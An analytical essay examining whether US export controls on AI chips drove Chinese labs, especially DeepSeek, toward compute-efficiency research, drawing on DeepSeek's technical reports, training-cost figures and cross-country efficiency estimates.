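# Constraint-driven innovation: whether export controls push Chinese AI labs toward efficiency research

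## The argument and the chip rules behind it

Constraint-driven innovation is the idea that a shortage of some input pushes people to invent ways of using less of it. In the debate over artificial intelligence, it refers to the narrower claim that US export controls, by keeping advanced chips from Chinese AI labs, led those labs to do more with less compute. Compute is the computing power available for training, experimenting with and running AI models, and it depends on the number and quality of a lab's chips. The controls, in force since October 2022, restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. A Chinese phrase for the idea is 算力受限下的创新, "innovation under limited compute". Many who hold this view also conclude that the controls have backfired.

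The argument spread through two releases by DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in late December 2024 and R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, on January 20, 2025. Within a week, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app on Apple's US store, and Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, had lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged R1 roughly equal to o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released the previous September, but was struck most by how little compute DeepSeek seemed to have needed. It called that efficiency "likely a knock-on effect" of the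 chip controls.

### What Washington restricted, and when

The controls have changed almost every year, and sometimes in both directions within a year.

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring licenses for advanced AI chips and for certain chipmaking equipment. This shut Nvidia's A100, then its best chip on the market, and its successor, the H100, out of China.
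- October 2023: the bureau rewrote its test to catch the A800 and H800, versions that Nvidia had altered for Chinese customers. Nvidia answered with a weaker chip, the H20.
- December 2024: the bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, along with more manufacturing tools. It also put 140 Chinese and China-linked entities on its trade blacklist, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records.
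- April 2025: the government told Nvidia that it would need a license for the H20 as well, by the chronology of Caixin Global (2025). It relented in July, and in August it approved sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.
- December 2025 and January 2026: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200. A rule of January 15 then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, and a 25 percent tariff secured the government's cut, an arrangement whose legality the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) treats as debatable.

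Chinese buyers needed approval from Beijing as well as Washington to import the H200, so Chinese labs dealing with scarcity in late 2026 were responding to both governments. Beijing, which wants its companies to use domestic chips, held back imports. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries only in August 2026, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping them. At that point, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese approval for large-scale import, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

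The memory restrictions arrived in the same month as V3, too late to have shaped it. If export controls influenced V3 and R1, it was through the 2022 and 2023 rules, and through one chip in particular.

### Why the H800 was legal for a year

DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s. That chip existed because the October 2022 rule restricted a processor only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its data exchange with other chips. The law firm Covington (2022) gives the data-exchange limit as 600 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions. A chip as powerful as the H100 but with slower links than that was legal to sell.

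So Nvidia slowed NVLink, its direct connection between neighboring chips, from 900 gigabytes a second on the H100 to 400 on the H800. Raw computing speed for AI work stayed the same. The Congressional Research Service also gives 400 for the H800, but it starts from 600, the speed of the older A100.

US officials had known that a loophole of this kind was possible but assumed that nobody could use it quickly, since designing a new chip usually takes years. CSIS learned from government and industry sources that the officials had overlooked Nvidia's ability to modify chips it had already designed. Nvidia's processors contain tiny electrical fuses that let the company switch off a defective part and still sell the rest. Blowing the right fuses on an A100 cut its link speed and turned it into an A800. The H800 also required some minor re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the government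 understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't close the loophole until October 2023.

Meanwhile, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China passed $9 billion, including some chips of little use for AI. There was almost no large-scale smuggling, because the chips sold legally were good enough.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped link speed from the test, so any chip scoring 4,800 or more on the bureau's scale of processing performance now needed a license. Chips scoring as low as 1,600 could also need one if their performance per square millimeter of silicon was high enough. Officials said the new thresholds would capture both the A800 and the H800, Export Compliance Daily reported.

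This matters for the causal claim because the H800 slowed communication between chips while leaving arithmetic at full speed. A large model is too big to train on one chip, so engineers divide the work among thousands, which must constantly pass intermediate results to one another. When that communication is slow, processors can end up idle while they wait for data. A lab using H800s therefore has a strong reason to improve communication between chips, but no more reason than any other lab to reduce the arithmetic. The H20 has the opposite limitation. It keeps fast memory, which helps in running a finished model, but *DeepSeek's Lesson* (RAND, 2025) puts its computing performance at 6.7 times worse than the H100's. Both cases are called "chip scarcity", but they would push research in different directions.

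### The case as its proponents make it

The best-known statement of the argument, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), appeared within days of the market shock. It argues that US companies had come to see more computing power as the way to build better models and spent accordingly, but that a lab with all the chips it wants is under less pressure to use them well. DeepSeek's engineers knew that they could not "brute-force their way" to the top by adding more chips, so they put their effort into training methods. The article summarizes this as "Scarcity fosters innovation." It also warns that China will inevitably make leading-edge chips of its own, and will then have both plentiful compute and the efficient methods it learned when chips were scarce.

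The piece also faults the controls for leaking, through a "robust black market" in chips and through remote access, the renting of restricted chips in data centers outside China. This complaint and the one about fostering innovation may both be fair, but they are in some tension, because the more the controls leaked, the less scarcity there was to foster innovation.

Angela Zhang (2025), a law professor at the University of Southern California, makes the causal claim most directly. In a passage that CSIS quotes, she argues that China's efficiency gains are "no accident" but "a direct response to the escalating export restrictions". She writes in Project Syndicate that the restrictions had the opposite of their intended effect, spurring the innovations that will let Chinese companies challenge America's technology giants.

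The claim depends on what Chinese labs would have done with unlimited chips, which neither text discusses at length. The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* includes a guess that without the controls, Chinese companies "might have just followed" the American path of massive capital investment. In October 2025 the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, cited a researcher who had worked in labs in both countries. The researcher described the American labs as scaling up with abundant chips while the Chinese ones tried to get the most out of each chip. On this account, Chinese researchers were substituting algorithms for hardware. This is one person's impression, reported second-hand, but it is relevant because it describes what people in the labs chose to work on.

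In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks proposed that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to others, the price change itself prompts invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". Economists call this induced innovation. The historian John Habakkuk later used similar reasoning to explain why the United States, where land was plentiful and workers scarce, adopted labor-saving machinery so readily in the nineteenth century. During the oil shocks of the 1970s, expensive fuel drew investment into efficient cars and heating, and some of the savings lasted after oil became cheap again. The Brookings warning about the long run relies on that persistence. A lab that cannot buy more chips because of export controls will treat the ones it has as if they were very expensive, even though the controls don't set a price.

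However, Hicks's idea supports a weaker conclusion than proponents sometimes draw from it. It predicts the direction of invention, but not that the inventor ends up better off than if the input had stayed cheap. For example, most drivers who bought efficient cars in the 1970s would have preferred cheap gasoline.

Some versions of the argument stay within that limit. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller wrote only that constraints on compute "likely catalysed some of these innovations", in an analysis summarized by CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University. Others have kept the stronger conclusion. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but cites DeepSeek's cheap and capable model as a sign that the policy rests on a misunderstanding of the technology it is meant to control. A later Brookings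 article applied the scarcity argument to the H20 and proposed another mechanism, that restricting imports will spur more AI investment inside China. That may well be true, but it is a claim about money and domestic industry, which evidence about algorithms cannot settle.

### Four links, and a way to add them up

The claim that scarcity made Chinese labs efficient and so defeated the controls is a series of four claims, each of which could be true even if the next is false.

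1. Chips were scarce. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, certainly thought so. He said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the chip bans were. Against that stand the year of legal H800 sales and the more than 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer had bought by mid-2022, before any controls, when only four other companies in China owned as many.
2. Scarcity changed what the labs researched. The evidence to look for is work that makes sense on a restricted chip and would be pointless on an unrestricted one.
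3. The labs became more efficient than they would otherwise have been. Improvement over time cannot show this, because everyone improves. CSIS cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that better algorithms and model designs multiply what a given amount of compute can do by about three every year.
4. The gain outweighed the lost compute. Only this one would mean that the controls had left Chinese labs more capable.

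CSIS calls Zhang's argument "deeply flawed", but grants that Chinese companies favored efficiency work, particularly work suited to the H800's limits, because it was the most attractive research path open to them. The remaining dispute is whether the labs gained any efficiency they would not have gained anyway, and whether any gain was enough.

How much is enough takes a little arithmetic. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute, thanks to better methods and data. Call it A, and call compute C. Their product is effective compute:

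E = A × C

According to the Epoch AI figures in the CSIS report, algorithms improve threefold a year and compute grows 4.6-fold, for a combined gain of 13.8-fold a year.

Suppose a hypothetical lab would have 100 units of compute and an efficiency of 1 without export controls, so its effective compute would be 100. Controls cut its compute to 25. In response, its engineers find methods that double its efficiency to 2, which brings effective compute to 2 × 25 = 50. The first three links all hold, but the lab has half the effective compute it would have had without controls. Because compute fell by a factor of four, efficiency would have to rise by more than a factor of four for the controls to make the lab more capable.

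The baseline in that example is the efficiency the lab would have reached by the same date without the controls. Suppose methods across the field improved threefold in the meantime. The lab would then have to become more than twelve times as efficient as it was at the start before anyone could say the controls had helped it. That is a factor of three to keep pace with the field, multiplied by a factor of four to make up for the missing chips.

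The Internet Governance Project suggests that if DeepSeek can consistently extract 10 to 20 times more performance from limited hardware, the gap in raw computing power becomes far less decisive. Those numbers seem to come from DeepSeek-OCR, a model that represents a page of text as a compressed image and reads it back with 97 percent accuracy at tenfold compression and about 60 percent at twentyfold. That is an impressive saving, but it applies to only one operation. A tenfold rise in A would cut the total compute needed to build an equally capable model to a tenth.

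A and C are also somewhat connected, although the formula treats them as separate. Labs discover better methods by running experiments, which use chips. RAND makes this point about American companies, whose larger chip supply lets them run far more experiments than their competitors. A shortage can therefore give engineers a stronger motive to look for savings but fewer chances to test their ideas.

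## What DeepSeek's engineering record shows

DeepSeek is a good place to look for research that makes sense only on a restricted chip, because it publishes unusually detailed accounts of how it builds its models. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, eight to a machine, and describes its methods in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), coauthored by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explains which hardware features led to which decisions.

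### Saving arithmetic and memory

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A conventional "dense" model uses all its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for every token. A mixture of experts divides most of its parameters into many small "expert" networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. In each expert layer, the router picks eight of 256 experts, and one additional expert handles every token. Zhao and colleagues put the training computation at 250 billion operations per token, against 394 billion for a dense 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series and 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B.

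DeepSeek had tested its version of this design a year earlier. In *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), a model with 16 billion parameters matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with about 40 percent of the computation. The underlying idea dates from the early 1990s, and Google had already applied it to large language models. DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous, and kept some of them always on.

Multi-head latent attention saves memory by shrinking the KV cache. A model generates each new token using all the earlier ones, through a mechanism called attention. The cache stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value, so that the chip doesn't have to recompute them. With long texts, the chip can spend more time reading this cache than calculating.

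V3 has 128 attention heads, which work in parallel, and each would ordinarily store a key and a value of 128 numbers apiece. That makes 128 × 128 × 2, or 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek instead stores one compressed vector:

c = W × h

Here h is the model's internal representation of the token, and W is a learned matrix. Other learned matrices turn c back into keys and values for all the heads. The vector c has 512 numbers, and the cache stores 64 more for the token's position, for a total of 576. Over V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, that comes to about 70 kilobytes per token.

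*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the reduction in cache size as up to 93.3 percent, but the figure depends on the comparison. V3 uses 86 percent less than Llama 3.1 405B, which needs 516 kilobytes per token. Llama already used a simpler method, in which several attention heads share keys and values, so Meta evidently wanted a smaller cache too, even though it had no trouble buying chips.

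DeepSeek also did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory each number takes and in theory doubles the speed of multiplication. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so numbers are scaled in groups to fit, and one unusually large value can force the chip to round the rest of its group too coarsely. DeepSeek's engineers kept the groups small, giving each run of 128 intermediate results and each 128-by-128 block of parameters its own scaling factor.

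DeepSeek's engineers also had to work around a limitation of the chip, which kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products. In one test this caused errors of nearly 2 percent, so they moved the running total to more precise circuits at short intervals. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the result from 16-bit training. The limitation affects Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, including the H100, so a lab with unrestricted chips would have faced it too.

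### Coping with slow links

Mixture of experts is in one respect an odd choice for an H800, because it reduces arithmetic, which the chip does at full speed, but adds communication between chips, which it handles badly. V3's experts were spread over 64 chips in eight machines. For every token, the chips had to send data to the chosen experts and then collect the results. DeepSeek's engineers found that this communication took about as long as the computation. If the chips had done the two in turn, they would have spent roughly half their time not computing.

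Traffic within a machine runs over NVLink at about 160 gigabytes per second in practice, while traffic between machines runs over InfiniBand at about 50. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four machines. For a token with eight experts, this cuts the trips over InfiniBand from as many as eight, one per machine, to at most four. NVLink then carries copies to the other chips in each machine.

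Zhao and colleagues present this limit as an adaptation to the H800. However, it reduces traffic over InfiniBand, whereas Nvidia had slowed NVLink. The ratio of the two speeds lets a token use an average of 3.2 experts per machine without added overhead, according to the calculation in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The same calculation gives about seven on an H100, where NVLink is 2.25 times as fast. The technique would therefore have worked even better on the H100, which DeepSeek couldn't buy.

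DeepSeek used a schedule it calls DualPipe to overlap most of the remaining communication with computation. Training a model involves a forward pass, which makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to correct the parameters. DualPipe pairs forward work from one batch of text with backward work from another, so that the chip computes on one while data for the other is in transit. It also feeds batches in from both ends of the chain of chips, which shortens the waits while the chain fills and empties. Those waits still took about 2 seconds of every 20-second training step. DualPipe also requires the chips to hold two copies of the parameters.

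Moving the data also takes processing power. Each H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its computing. DeepSeek reserved 20 of them, or 15 percent, for communication, even after its engineers had tuned the code with low-level Nvidia instructions. They disliked this arrangement and asked chipmakers for a separate processor to handle communication.

Finally, DeepSeek did not use tensor parallelism during training. This standard method splits the arithmetic of a single layer among several chips, which must then exchange results constantly. Zhao and colleagues say they left it out because it was inefficient with the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth.

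| Technique | Do DeepSeek's engineers tie it to the H800? | Did it exist earlier or elsewhere? | Would a lab with plenty of chips want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | No, they cite training cost | Yes | Yes |
| Latent attention | No, they cite memory | This form was new, but others had shrunk the cache | Yes |
| 8-bit training | Partly, but the flaw is in the H100 too | Yes, Nvidia's software supported it | Yes |
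| Four-machine limit | Yes | DeepSeek-V2 had a similar limit | Yes, if traffic between machines is the bottleneck |
| DualPipe | Yes | It builds on earlier schedules | Yes, though it gains less with light traffic |
| 20 units for communication | Yes | Nvidia's own communication software also occupies computing units | Only as far as necessary |
| No tensor parallelism in training | Yes | Yes, other ways of dividing the work were standard | Much less |

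Only the last row is mainly about the link that Nvidia slowed. The techniques that save the most arithmetic and memory are useful on any chip.

But DeepSeek was also short of chips. Its network design could in theory connect 16,384 of them, but Zhao and colleagues write that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" the company deployed just over 2,000. This is the most direct evidence of scarcity in DeepSeek's papers. Having fewer chips gave the engineers a reason to reduce computation as well as data traffic, but a small budget would have given them the same reason. In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues note that giant clusters are too expensive for smaller teams and compare DeepSeek's position with that of Mistral, a French startup that can buy whatever Nvidia chips it can afford.

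### What $5.576 million paid for

The claim that DeepSeek had built a leading model for under $6 million did much to make its efficiency famous. The number comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
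| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The GPU-hours are consistent with the other figures in DeepSeek's report. Training took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, so 14.8 trillion tokens required 2.664 million. With 2,048 GPUs running at once, that takes about 54 days.

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total isn't what DeepSeek spent on hardware. The engineers state that the total also leaves out all earlier research and experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data". The last stage looks especially cheap because V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, whose training is not in the total.

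A rough calculation suggests how much compute those experiments used. To check 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained a model about the size of V2 on roughly a trillion tokens, once with 8-bit numbers and once with 16-bit. V2 needs 155 billion operations per token, compared with 250 billion for V3. If both runs had been as efficient as V3's, they would have taken about 220,000 chip-hours, or 8 percent of the official total, for one test of one technique. The $5.576 million is therefore a fair price for repeating the final run with a known method, but a poor measure of the compute a lab needs to develop that method.

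### High-Flyer's habits before the controls

The main alternative to the scarcity explanation is that DeepSeek's engineers were already pursuing efficiency. High-Flyer had its 10,000 A100s before the first export controls, and *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the firm's engineers connected them.

Nvidia's standard machine, the DGX-A100, had eight chips closely linked by NVLink and nine network cards. High-Flyer built its 2021 cluster with plug-in versions of the A100 instead, using one network card for every eight chips and, at first, no NVLink. Each machine did matrix arithmetic at about 83 percent of the DGX's speed for 60 percent of the price. The network saved even more, because it used 122 switches where a DGX cluster of the same size would need 1,320. Altogether, High-Flyer's cluster cost about half as much as the DGX equivalent.

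The engineers wrote a program called HFReduce to make up for the slow links. It uses each machine's ordinary processor to add up the AI chips' results, which leaves those chips free to keep computing. In tests, HFReduce moved data between machines at 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for Nvidia's own software on the same hardware. The engineers added NVLink only later, when large language models required it.

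In 2021, before the export controls, this group bought hardware with slow links because it was cheaper, then overlapped communication with computation to compensate. It did much the same with the H800 a few years later. This is the best evidence against the claim that DeepSeek learned to be efficient because of the controls. However, the engineers could have bought faster links in 2021 if they needed them, an option they didn't have with the H800. The controls may have pushed the same people further in a direction they already favored.

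Liang said in July 2024 that the company's problem was chip bans, not money, which fits this mixed picture. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which introduces a translation of that interview, reports that High-Flyer fully funded the company and that it had no plans to raise money elsewhere. A lack of cash therefore doesn't explain V3's economy very well. Liang had also wanted a large supply of chips from early on. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that one business partner remembered him talking about a 10,000-chip cluster without being able to say much about why he wanted it. Still, even with money for 10,000 chips, High-Flyer took care to halve the cost of the cluster.

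### From V3 to V4

If DeepSeek designed parts of V3 around the H800, it should drop those parts first when its hardware or software improves. DeepSeek's next major model is a partial test of this. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the new series keeps the mixture of experts but drops V3's limit of four machines per token, and DeepSeek redesigned how it divides the work to keep training efficient. The limit had restricted the router's choice of experts, so it makes sense that DeepSeek removed it once it could.

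The company's newer savings are mostly in memory and in the computation needed to run the model. V4 can take in a million tokens at once. At that length its larger version, V4-Pro, needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the cache that the earlier V3.2 needed. Some of V4's layers merge the cache entries for every few tokens into one and read only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge many more tokens at a time and read all the merged entries. V4 also stores its experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers. On existing chips this saves memory without raising peak arithmetic speed, though DeepSeek expects that future hardware could make the multiplication a third more efficient.

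DeepSeek still works on hiding communication, and it has worked out how fast a link needs to be. For each token sent to an expert, the chip performs 6hd operations and transfers 3h bytes, where h is the length of the token's representation and d is the width of the expert. Communication stays hidden as long as

compute speed ÷ link speed ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d

For V4-Pro, 2d is 6,144 operations per byte, so each gigabyte per second of link speed can support about 6.1 trillion operations per second. A faster link gains little beyond that ratio, and DeepSeek advises chipmakers not to keep adding bandwidth past it. If that is right, software has removed much of the handicap that the 2022 rule imposed, at least for models of this design. As proponents of the scarcity argument expect, the method should remain useful if the shortage ends.

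The engineers tested the program that does this on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend, an AI chip made in China. It ran typical workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as versions that did not combine the steps. The tests show that DeepSeek writes software for Chinese hardware, a plausible response to the controls, but they don't show which chips trained V4.

Despite its efficiency gains, DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train V4-Pro as it did to train V3. This rough estimate comes from multiplying the number of parameters each model uses per token by the number of tokens it was trained on. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, compared with 37 billion and 14.8 trillion for V3.

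### How far one lab's record goes

Other Chinese labs have since adopted latent attention, including Moonshot in Kimi K2, Zhipu in GLM-5 and Ant Group in Ling-2.5. Scarcity may have encouraged them, but a smaller cache also lowers the cost of serving every customer, and DeepSeek had published the method for anyone to copy. Because these labs face the same export controls as DeepSeek, it is impossible to tell from their choices how much the shortage mattered compared with the technique's other advantages.

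DeepSeek's papers are good evidence of how its engineers fitted V3 to the H800, but weaker evidence of their motives, since a paper about matching a model to its hardware will tend to explain decisions by the hardware. The papers don't show what the same team would have built on H100s. The engineers compared 8-bit training with 16-bit training on their own chips, which measures how much the technique saves but not whether they would have developed it if they had ten times as many chips.

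## Whether Chinese labs get more from each unit of compute

DeepSeek's papers cannot show whether Chinese labs as a group are unusually efficient, because that requires comparing the compute each country's labs have with the models they produce. Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic, who write the newsletter Exponential View, attempted this comparison after visiting 14 Chinese AI and robotics organizations, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance. They concluded that Chinese labs get 4 to 7 times as much capability from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's quality to the compute used to train it. Huxiu published their essay in Chinese translation as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026).

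### How Azhar and Petrovic reach 4 to 7

Azhar and Petrovic start with all the AI compute deployed in each country. The United States had about three times as much as China in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. At the end of 2025, Chinese labs had roughly what American labs had two years earlier. They also assume that half of China's compute was serving customers, which would put its training compute at the American level of mid-2023. If capability depended on compute alone, Chinese models should have been at least two years behind.

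The measured lag was much shorter. DeepSeek put it at three to six months, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put it at eight. Azhar and Petrovic attribute the difference to efficiency, and a short calculation comes close to their result. If an 8-fold gap in total compute equals two years, compute grows about 2.8-fold a year. A lag of eight months then accounts for a factor of 2 in the gap, which leaves a factor of 4 to explain. A lag of three months leaves a factor of 6.

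The assumption about customers is not well supported. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese services processed 9,000 trillion tokens in February 2026, more than twice the total for the main Western providers. But the translators note that China's National Data Administration reported about 140 trillion tokens a day for March, less than half the daily rate implied by that estimate. Using the official figure, the Chinese and Western totals would be about equal.

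Every lab told the visitors that it was short of compute, which meant fewer experiments and smaller models. Researchers described the competition between labs as *juǎn*, or "rolling inward", meaning that everyone works hard just to keep up. In Shanghai, engineers took the visitors to bars, then went back to work at one in the morning. Yet most labs publish their methods and release their models, so good ideas spread quickly. The main exception is ByteDance, which has far more money and compute than the others. Kevin Xu, an investor on the same trip, writes in Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) that many of the core researchers are doctoral students on internships of a year or two, with full access to the labs' compute.

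According to Huxiu's summary of the essay, several labs adopt only changes that improve efficiency by 20 percent or more. This may be a sensible way to ration experiments, but a lab that followed the rule strictly would reject four separate 5 percent improvements that together would raise efficiency by more than 20 percent.

Azhar and Petrovic also cite prices. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost 11 times as much per input token as DeepSeek's V4-Pro and 28 times as much per output token. Zhipu reports a gross margin of 50 percent on its cheap model, so a low price doesn't necessarily mean a lab is selling at a loss. But prices reflect the seller's margin and the cost of running a model, and they are weak evidence of how much compute was used to train it.

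### Allowing for progress that all labs share

The factor of 4 to 7 is a residual, meaning that everything the compute figures don't explain is counted as Chinese efficiency. Its biggest weakness is that it assumes constant training efficiency, although CSIS cites a threefold yearly improvement in methods. A Chinese lab with 2023 quantities of compute still has the methods of 2025, so its models should be better than those trained with the same compute in 2023.

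A better benchmark uses effective compute, the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency. Let G be the compute gap and g the yearly growth of effective compute at the frontier. If labs in both countries have equally good methods, then

lag in years = ln G ÷ ln g

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so g is 12. An 8-fold gap then gives a lag of 2.08 ÷ 2.48, or 0.84 years, so Chinese labs with no special advantage in efficiency would be about ten months behind.

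If the observed lag, L, is shorter than that, the remaining advantage is

advantage = G ÷ g^L

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Chinese labs' advantage in compute efficiency comes to 1.9 times with a seven-month lag and 1.5 times with an eight-month lag.

The result is larger if it is based on the gap in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5 and Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2 Thinking, a 16-fold difference, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. The table shows how the illustrative result changes with the growth rate, for lags of seven to eight months.

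| Assumed yearly growth | Lag expected from an 8-fold gap | Advantage left by an 8-fold gap in all compute | Advantage left by a 16-fold gap in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 2.8-fold, efficiency constant | 24 months | 4.0 to 4.4 | 8.0 to 8.7 |
| Compute 1.6-fold, efficiency 3-fold | 16 months | 2.8 to 3.2 | 5.6 to 6.4 |
| Compute 4-fold, efficiency 3-fold | 10 months | 1.5 to 1.9 | 3.1 to 3.8 |
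| Compute 4.6-fold, efficiency 3-fold | 10 months | 1.4 to 1.7 | 2.8 to 3.5 |
| Compute 4-fold, efficiency 10.8-fold | 7 months | 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.3 to 1.8 |

The first row approximates Azhar and Petrovic's assumption. The second uses the growth in training compute from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which was surprisingly slow. Growth from GPT-4 to xAI's Grok 4, a much larger run, was close to fourfold a year. The fourth row uses the growth rates that CSIS took from Epoch AI.

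The efficiency rate in the last row comes from Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, which reports that open models' capability per parameter doubled every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025. That rate is probably too high for this purpose, because developers can improve a small model by training it longer, which saves parameters but not training compute.

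The efficiency estimate depends even more on the lag than on the growth rate. Epoch AI's measurements of the lag range from 4 to 14 months. With an 8-fold gap in total compute and 12-fold yearly growth, a 4-month lag implies that Chinese labs are 3.5 times as efficient as American ones, while a 14-month lag implies that they are less than half as efficient. The choice of benchmarks can easily move the lag by a few months, so these estimates are not accurate to even one decimal place.

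The result also depends on which models are compared. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores about the same as Kimi K2 Thinking on Epoch AI's index, but Alibaba seems to have used 3.6 times as much compute to train it. If Qwen3-Max is used for the comparison instead, the compute gap with GPT-5 is 4.4-fold and the Chinese advantage disappears. Grok 4 scores below GPT-5 despite an estimated 7.6 times as much training compute. Labs within one country can therefore differ in efficiency by as much as Azhar and Petrovic infer between the two countries.

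One closer comparison does favor the Chinese labs. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Alibaba each released an open model trained with just under 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 145.3 on the index, compared with 139.6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, though their margins of error overlap slightly. However, OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss and may not have put its best methods into the open model.

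### Was DeepSeek-V3 on trend?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied similar reasoning to DeepSeek in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before V3 came out, so ordinary progress would have made an equally good model three to four times cheaper. He judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by about a factor of two in compute. Multiplying these two factors, he concluded that V3 would be on trend even if it had cost an eighth as much to train as its American predecessors. In his view, the novelty was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

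Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls, but his arithmetic can be checked. Epoch AI's rough estimates support his assumption that DeepSeek used an eighth of the compute for V3 that Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. His discount for quality is harder to defend, because an updated V3 from March 2025 scores 136.5 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of the original Sonnet's 130.0 and roughly level with a later version. Without the discount, the trend explains a three- to fourfold saving and leaves a factor of 2 to 2.7 unexplained. So V3 was probably somewhat more efficient than the trend predicted, though by much less than the public reaction suggested. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds no strong evidence of a Chinese efficiency advantage in either DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2.

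### Hidden chips and borrowed capability

Some of the remaining difference may come from uncounted compute. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, but the discrepancy suggests that many servers reach China through other countries.

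Azhar and Petrovic include Chinese companies' use of data centers in Malaysia and Singapore, but any chips they missed would make Chinese labs look more efficient than they are. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* uses a gap of about 6-fold in total compute. Using 6 instead of 8 would reduce every advantage in the table's third column by a quarter.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, could account for more. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of extracting "capabilities worth billions" from American models, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The agencies said this had let DeepSeek understate V3's training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

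Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers distillation as one of three ways for a lab to overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than it helps the other.

The first way is to invent better methods faster. A shortage of compute may encourage bold ideas, since a failed experiment costs less when the training run is small. But rich labs can run more experiments and pay more for talent. They also benefit more from inventions whose savings grow with scale, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Epoch AI points out that many of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, and it thinks rich labs have the advantage here, if anyone does.

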